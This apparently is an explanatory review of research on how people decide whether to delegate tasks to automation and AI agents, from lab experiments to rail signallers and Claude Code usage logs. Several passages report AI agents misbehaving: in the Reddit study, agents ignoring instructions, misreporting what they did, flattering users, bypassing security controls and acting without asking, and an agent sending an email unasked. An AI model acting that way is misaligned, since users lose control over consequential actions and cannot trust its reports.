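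The risks of the two options can also differ, and a cautious person may keep a task because doing so seems safer. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a method that accounts for this difference. The researcher first finds the point at which a person is indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. The person then puts a cash value on each option's gamble, without knowing that the gambles relate to delegation. If they value the gamble from keeping the decision at €8 and the gamble from delegating at €9, control must have been worth €1 to them. The study found that a large majority of people valued decision rights beyond what they could earn by using them.

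Freundt, Herz and Kopp found in *Choosing (not) to choose* that most people valued making their own choices, but a substantial minority preferred not to. An average control premium therefore combines people who would pay to keep a task with people who would pay to give it up. This might be one reason why, in many experiments, a few people delegate a lot while most delegate little.

These experiments mostly involved giving up control to another person, and people may have reasons to resist this that don't apply to a machine. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, a 2020 study in France and Japan, compared three possible motives for keeping control: independence from other people, power over them, and self-reliance. It reports that only self-reliance mattered significantly, in both countries. People who want to rely on themselves have the same reason to keep a task from an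 AI as from a colleague, so the control premium probably applies to automation too.

Researchers can directly measure a person's preference for or against automation by varying the payment for delegating. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, propose a menu of such payments. For example, a person might refuse to delegate to an equally accurate algorithm without payment but agree to do so for 50 cents. The person's choices across the menu show how strong the preference is, as well as its direction, which is all a single yes-or-no choice would show.

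A control premium also affects which choices count as mistakes. Someone who knowingly gives up 10% of their earnings to do a task themselves delegates too little by the researcher's calculation, but may be getting what they want. The same preference is harder to defend in a pilot or plant operator, because passengers and employers bear much of the loss.

### Blame for harm to others

In most of these experiments, people decided only about their own money. They might be more reluctant to delegate if a mistake would hurt somebody else; Lehman's student refused because lives were at risk. But delegating might also let people avoid the blame.

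In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), 149 participants at a German university solved ten visual puzzles. Each then decided whether a third person's payment should depend on the participant's own answers or on an agent's. For 76 participants the agent was another person in the session, and for 73 it was an algorithm. Feier and colleagues programmed the algorithm to do as well as the people in the room, and showed participants how many errors the possible agents had made.

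Participants also evaluated someone else's decision to delegate or not. They could raise or lower that person's payment by up to €4, and chose an amount for each possible case before learning which one applied. The table shows the average changes in payment, which were all increases, even after a wrong answer.

| Case | Agent was a person | Agent was an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, own work | €2.03 | €2.38 |
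| Right answer, delegated | €2.09 | €2.70 |
| Wrong answer, own work | €0.73 | €0.85 |
| Wrong answer, delegated | €0.83 | €1.30 |

After a wrong answer, participants gave €0.44 more to someone who had delegated to the algorithm than to someone who had used their own work (p = 0.041). When the person had delegated to a human instead, the difference was €0.10 and not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

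The evidence for that contrast is weak. Judging from the reported p-values, the gap between €0.44 and €0.10 could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.2). Participants also gave €0.32 more for delegating to the algorithm when the answer was right. That difference wasn't significant either, but it is almost as large as the one after a wrong answer, so people may simply have approved of using the algorithm.

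Participants delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to another person 46% of the time. The difference was not significant, but the data are consistent with a delegation rate up to about 26 percentage points higher for the algorithm. Participants who thought they had made more errors were more likely to delegate, whether to the algorithm or to a person, and each additional error they estimated multiplied the odds by about 1.5.

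Overall, 51% of participants delegated. The agents were as accurate as the participants, so roughly half should have delegated to give the third person the best chance. The overall rate is therefore no evidence of under-delegation, although some of the wrong people may have delegated. Participants had already done the puzzles and had a realistic idea of their errors, which may have helped them decide. Evaluators didn't punish delegation in any of the four cases, so a fear of being blamed for delegating would have been misplaced.

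If people do get less blame when a machine decides, they have a reason to delegate too much. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments in which people could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves, but over 84% were dishonest when they only had to set a goal for an AI that reported it. These figures show how people behave once they delegate, not how often they choose to. But Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found in two experiments with 5,639 participants that people were keener to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to another person. So responsibility for others doesn't consistently stop people from delegating to machines.

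### Advisers and delegates in a negotiation

In negotiations, one person's best choice depends on what the others do. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players did not know one another's values. They received $10 plus a bonus, averaging $4.50, that depended on how much value they gained.

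Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same language model:

- **Adviser:** it recommended an offer or response, which the player could change.
- **Coach:** it commented on what the player planned to do.
- **Delegate:** it acted for the player, who could see its reasons but could not stop it.

Players chose on each turn whether to use the AI's help. Afterwards, 44% said they would prefer the adviser in another game, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them. Yet groups did best with the delegate, gaining about 62% of the maximum possible value, compared with 54% with the adviser and 54% for groups without AI in an earlier experiment.

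The delegate's advantage over no AI was significant before correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.03) but not after (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from a separate experiment, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed to the advantage.

The option people prefer may not serve an individual player less well, although Zhu and colleagues describe it that way. In the games with a delegate, players who used it for at least one offer gained 20.1% of the maximum group value on average, while those who never used it gained 21.8%. The delegate proposed larger trades that were particularly good for the people receiving them, so a player might do best by negotiating personally while the other two delegate.

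The players who delegated may also have been weaker negotiators. People who found the game more demanding used AI more and earned less, so the figures don't establish that delegating lowered anyone's earnings. To find the best choice for an individual, researchers would have to randomly choose which players in a group delegate.

People also used the adviser and the delegate at more similar rates than their stated preferences would suggest. They used the adviser for 55% of their offers and the delegate for 49%. For responses to other people's offers, the rates were 29% and 26%. Many players who said they preferred an adviser must therefore have delegated when they had the chance.

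In their comments, players gave various reasons for staying in charge. One liked having full control with the adviser, and another who wanted no AI did not trust "AI bots". People who trusted AI more before the game also used it more, though the correlation was only about 0.25. Zhu and colleagues deliberately did not tell players how well the AI negotiated. They acknowledge that players may have kept control because they were unsure of the AI's ability rather than because they valued control for its own sake.

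### Quiz experts who delegated for too long

When automation does a task by default, people can go from delegating too little to delegating too much. In Gor and colleagues' quiz tournament, AI teammates answered on their own unless their team muted them, and teams that muted them usually did so too late. The 24 matches paired 23 human players with 16 AI agents and produced 387 delegation decisions.

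A correct answer earned 10 points and an early wrong answer lost 5. AI teammates were wrong 29.4% of the time when they answered, so each of their answers was worth about 5.6 points on average. Human players were wrong 20% of the time, so their answers were worth about 7. But an AI teammate that answered first also prevented human teammates from answering a question they might have got right, so muting an AI could help a team even if the AI scored points on average.

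Gor and colleagues' more reliable finding is that most mutings came late. They also report that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, and suggest that teams gave up on AI teammates prematurely, but this average doesn't fit their other figures. The 18% of mutings that came too early were 9.8 questions early on average, so the overall average could be at most 1.8 questions early, even before counting the late ones.

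Teams did respond to evidence, muting an AI teammate less when it had recently been accurate and more on subjects such as music, where the AI agents were weak. They treated advice differently from delegation. In some rounds, teams muted every AI teammate. But in the other part of the game, where they could see the AI's answers before choosing, they adopted one 96% of the time when they had no confident answer of their own. Those choices show compliance rather than delegation, because the team kept the final decision.

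The hindsight benchmark is also limited because Gor and colleagues calculated it in points, while the prizes of $150, $100 and $50 went to the top three teams in each tournament. A team that is behind may sensibly leave an erratic AI teammate active, because the team needs a lucky run to win. The 387 decisions also came from only nine teams, so they are far from independent.

### What the paid tasks leave out

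These experiments leave out much of what operators deal with, which makes the best choice easier to calculate. The people labelling photographs had no other task that suffered while they worked, and the next photograph didn't appear until they had finished. Delegating saved them time but didn't free attention for anything else that earned money. For an operator with several tasks running at once, freeing attention may be the main reason to delegate, so the best delegation rate could be much higher.

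Handing over a task was also easy. People pressed one button for each photograph, and Feier's participants decided after they had finished the puzzles. Quiz players had to answer quickly but decided about muting between questions. None of them had to stop urgent work to set up the automation, as Kirlik's helicopter operators did, or take back a task that had gone wrong halfway through. With these burdens, keeping a task would more often be the better choice.

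The quiz players averaged 3.2 years of competitive experience but had only a few rounds to learn how good their AI teammates were. Most participants in the other experiments had no special training. Trained operators should know more about the automation they use and about their own ability. However, Fügener and colleagues mention earlier research in which experts judged the limits of their knowledge no better than novices, and sometimes worse.

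A simulator experiment with payments could include all of this. If Lehman's students earned money for accuracy on both tasks, as suggested earlier, the experimenter could have each student do the search manually in some blocks and leave it to the automation in others. The results would be used to calculate how much that student would earn by delegating. In the remaining blocks, students would choose whether to delegate. Asking them beforehand how well they expected to do each way would show whether those who delegated too little had misjudged their ability or were giving up money to stay in control.

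## Surveys and field records of delegation

Evidence from outside the laboratory covers people who have used automation for years, but researchers have less control over what these people do and know less about what else they could have done.

### Rail signallers and automatic route setting

Signallers in British rail control centres set the routes that trains take through junctions and stations. An Automated Route Setting (ARS) system can do this for them. It follows the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers can switch ARS off entirely, switch it off for one stretch of track, or set a route before it does. They rarely switch it off entirely, so their usual choice is whether to set a particular route themselves.

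Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers at eight workstations, all of whom had worked with ARS for at least five years. An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, and observed three of them twice, for a total of 24 sessions. The signallers also rated their agreement with 19 statements about ARS.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
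|---|---|---|
| Only monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0–21% |
| Not signalling (chatting, reading, making tea) | 22% | 4–66% |

Signallers spent almost half their time only monitoring, even though automatic route setting (ARS) set most of the routes and most sessions ran smoothly. None left the workstation for as long as three minutes. Signallers sat back and relaxed during some of the monitoring, but it still took up time that delegation might have freed. Only one signaller chose to work without ARS, so the study can't show how much time ARS saved overall.

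ARS doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers must predict it from experience. In the pilot study, some sat upright with a hand on the trackball, waiting for the right moment to step in. A typical intervention took about eight seconds, which implies roughly 60 interventions per session. Signallers agreed that ARS works well in normal conditions but not during disruption, and most thought it less competent than themselves. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers learn which situations ARS handles well and take over in the others, which would mean that ARS helps them least during disruption, when they are busiest.

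Balfe and colleagues describe the interventions as disuse, but a signaller who overrides a poor decision is using ARS sensibly. The observations don't show what ARS would have done if the signaller had not intervened.

The eight signallers who intervened least relative to others at the same workstation trusted ARS more than the five who intervened most. They were also more likely to say they understood how it works and why it makes its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical work.

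The evidence for that conclusion is weak, though the conclusion is plausible. Balfe and colleagues compared groups on 19 statements for each of three activities. Nine of the 57 differences were significant, and about three would be expected by chance. One of the nine was about relying on ARS to function as it should, and it was almost as strong as the differences in understanding. All the signallers also used the same dependable system, so reliability could explain little of the difference between them. Reliability often matters in laboratory experiments because researchers deliberately vary it.

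It is also unclear whether intervening often is a stable habit. One signaller intervened at very different rates in two sessions at the same workstation, although both sessions ran smoothly.

### What people say they would delegate

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that four factors influence whether people want to delegate a task to AI: their motivation to do it themselves, its difficulty, the risk if it goes wrong, and their trust in the AI. They collected 1,000 responses from Mechanical Turk workers about 100 tasks. For each task, people chose between working alone, leading with the AI's help, helping while the AI led, and full automation.

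People most often chose to lead the task themselves with the AI's help. Trust correlated most strongly with wanting more automation. People wanted less automation for tasks they thought required social skills or creativity. Motivation and risk did not correlate significantly with the choice after correction for multiple tests.

On average, people did not prefer full automation for any of the 100 tasks. However, each average came from only about five people, and a task could qualify only if at least three of them chose full automation. People disagreed widely about the same task, including whether to delegate cleaning the house, so averages near either extreme were unlikely. A sizable minority could still have wanted full automation of a given task.

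Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey had 45 scenarios across nine areas of life, such as travel, health and work, and each person considered one from each area. For each scenario, they said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

Of the 2,601 ratings, 15% were "the entire amount" of the task, 26% were "a lot" and 16% were "none". The share of "the entire amount" ratings was highest for communication (25%) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (10%).

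Wheeler and colleagues coded these answers from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task) and estimated how they varied with people's other answers. The table shows the estimated difference in desired automation with the other factors in the model held constant.

| Factor | Difference in desired automation |
|---|---|
| One point more trust in the AI agent | +0.47 |
| One point more desire for the AI to lead a human-AI team | +0.20 |
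| Has used AI for this task before | +0.16 |
| One point more expected financial savings | +0.07 |
| One point more worry about a less fulfilling life | −0.08 |
| One point more concern about privacy | 0.00 (not significant) |
| One point more collaboration thought necessary | +0.01 (not significant) |

Trust predicted these preferences much better than it predicted delegation in most of the simulator experiments. This may be because the survey compared two opinions that people gave within minutes of each other. Someone who says they trust an agent with a task will probably also say they would let it do the task, whether or not they would actually hand it over when busy.

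Privacy may influence what people want to delegate even though its coefficient is close to zero. If people trust an agent less because they worry about their data, the coefficient will not include that effect in a model that holds trust constant.

### Doing the work and having the final say

Wheeler and colleagues argue that people separate how much of a task an AI does from how involved they stay and who has final authority. People's ratings support the first distinction, because those who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want the AI to do less of it, controlling for their other answers.

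The evidence about who should have final authority comes from written answers about how the AI should do the task. One person wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find an appointment but ask before confirming. Wheeler and colleagues describe this as a recurring preference for bounded autonomy, but only 8.8% of the 2,156 answers they could classify explicitly asked for review, approval or another form of control. The share of people who want such control may be much higher, because the question did not ask about authority and people may have assumed they would keep it.

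An AI agent that finds an appointment and waits for approval has taken over the search but not the decision. Researchers who ask only how much of the work the AI should do may record this as almost complete delegation.

### Regret after an agent acts

Stated preferences can change once people see an agent at work. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students, who had little experience with agents, rated each task from 1 to 5 on several measures.

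| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted to approve first | Wanted to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

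All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, including one who acknowledged telling it to. Many thought the email itself was adequate. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which people accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their approval.

They suggest that students reacted to an action that was irreversible and visible to someone else, rather than to high stakes, because checking the assignment had higher stakes but produced no such reaction. In that task, however, the agent only told students which file to submit and left the decision to them. Sending the email was delegation, while acting on the agent's advice about the assignment would have been compliance. The email also received the lowest rating for success, which could explain part of the fall in trust.

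The experimenters told students to use the agent for every task, so the study does not measure how often students would choose to delegate. Good results did not remove the desire to check. Students rated the agent's success in finding the deadline at 4.80 but still rated their wish to verify the answer at 3.45. These ratings don't show whether students would check the answer or how long checking would take.

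In a screening survey of 64 students, 42% were comfortable sharing control with an automated system and 33% preferred mostly manual control. Only 6% preferred to delegate fully.

### Failures and the work of supervision

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong after people delegate. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect, and found 6,623 cases in 4,367 posts. In the most common cases, the agent kept running without making progress (15%), ignored an explicit instruction (13%), departed from the expected plan (12%) or misreported what it had done (10%).

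The title comes from a user who described "babysitting" an agent so closely that the task took several times longer than doing it alone. In terms of the cost-benefit rule, monitoring took more attention than delegation freed. The account shows that this can happen, but not how often.

Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, of which each person rated five. The kinds that people rated as more severe also tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice (correlation −0.61). These included bypassing security controls and taking consequential actions without asking. People who had experienced a failure generally rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. But the ratings based on experience leave out failures that people never noticed.

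Failures that are hard to notice make monitoring slow because users have to check successful tasks as well as failed ones. Suppose an agent fails on one task in 20, checking each task takes ten minutes, and an undetected failure takes two hours to repair. Checking all 20 tasks takes 200 minutes and saves at most 120. A user would do better not to check, unless a failure could cause much greater harm or a quicker check would find it.

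Some users changed how they supervised agents. One discarded an agent's changes, redid the work by hand and began to review every change before accepting it, but was still somewhat likely to delegate again. People who had experienced a failure were more likely than those who imagined one to suggest changing the instructions or checking by hand. The participants were frequent users, so the study provides little evidence about people who gave up on agents after a failure.

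Unprompted recall and online posts are poor guides to how common failures are. Before seeing any examples, participants described only 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people later asked about it said they had experienced it. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to the share of participants who had experienced it (correlation 0.03). Each share came from only 14 to 17 people, which would weaken any correlation, but counting posts still can't replace asking a defined group of users.

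### How often users let an agent act without approval

Usage logs don't depend on people remembering what they did. The AI company Anthropic keeps such logs for its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent originally asked users for approval before each action, but they could also let it act without asking.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.

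Anthropic interprets this to mean that as people gain experience, they stop checking each action beforehand and instead let the agent work, stepping in when necessary. This makes sense, because someone who approves every action can redirect the agent at the next prompt without interrupting it. But experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

The figures don't prove that individuals delegate more as they gain experience. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to work without approvals from the start, while more cautious people used the agent less or stopped. Researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session to separate learning from this kind of selection.

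Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. Anthropic suggests that many people approve individual actions by reflex. The 97% approval rate measures compliance, but it is not enough to show that people approve by reflex, because most actions are probably safe.

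A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. This is closer to a measure of delegation, but it covers only sessions in which the person had already given the agent something to do. Turning off approvals hands over the supervision of individual steps, and the person may have handed over the task itself whether or not approvals were on.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a second automated system checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. The change should reduce the user's monitoring effort, but it makes later logs harder to interpret, because a session without manual approvals may reflect the default rather than the user's choice. Researchers could learn more from how many people switch back to manual approval.

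### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its own work it delegates. In September 2026, it estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

The 26% is the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude led under human supervision, not a delegation rate. Leading the work also doesn't mean having the final say, since people may set the goal and decide whether to use the result.

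A share of work depends on how each task is weighted. If Claude leads 26 one-hour tasks and people lead 74 four-hour tasks, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only about 8% of the hours.

The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Models can classify far more work than people can, but they may rate Claude as leading when a person made the important decisions earlier or outside the records. Independent people could rate a sample of the same work to measure this error. The comparison between months is also valid only if "leads" meant the same thing in both. A modest rating error would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, though it could make the August figure too high or too low.

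Even if the rise is accurate, employees may not have handed over tasks they used to do. If people lead 100 tasks and Claude then leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share rises from zero to 26%. The organisation has delegated more work, but employees still do everything they did before. To distinguish extra work from handed-over work, Anthropic would need to report the amount of work led by people as well as the percentage led by Claude.

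### Tasks that never reach the agent

Surveys can cover tasks that people would refuse to delegate, but respondents report only what they intend to do. Logs record what people did, though usually only after they opened the program. If a programmer fixes a bug by hand, the agent's logs don't include it, so the logs alone can't show what share of tasks people delegate.

Suppose Farah has ten tasks in a week and gives eight to an agent, approving every action. Goran has 40 tasks and also gives eight to the agent, but lets it act without approval. Farah has delegated 80% of her tasks and Goran 20%, but someone who saw only the logs would find eight sessions each and could conclude that Goran delegates more freely.

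The measured share of delegation can also depend on which records are used. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index, a report on how people use Claude, classed just over half of conversations on the Claude.ai website as collaborative, while use through programs that connect to Claude directly was mostly automated. Neither source includes tasks that people did without Claude. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) that it had lacked information about Claude's effects outside user sessions.

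Researchers can calculate the share of tasks that operators delegate where an organisation keeps a separate list of tasks. A railway timetable shows which trains need routes, so researchers could calculate a delegation rate for every shift if they had a record of whether automatic route setting (ARS) or the signaller set each route. Many software teams keep a list of bugs and planned features, which researchers could match with a coding agent's logs. They would still have to decide which tasks the agent could reasonably have done, and how to count large tasks that people split between themselves and the agent.

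*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers with 53 interviews and records of Claude Code use. A similar study that also listed everything those employees had to do could identify the tasks they never gave to the agent. Interviewers could then ask each person whether they kept those tasks because they doubted the agent's ability, wanted to do the work themselves, or expected checking to take too long.
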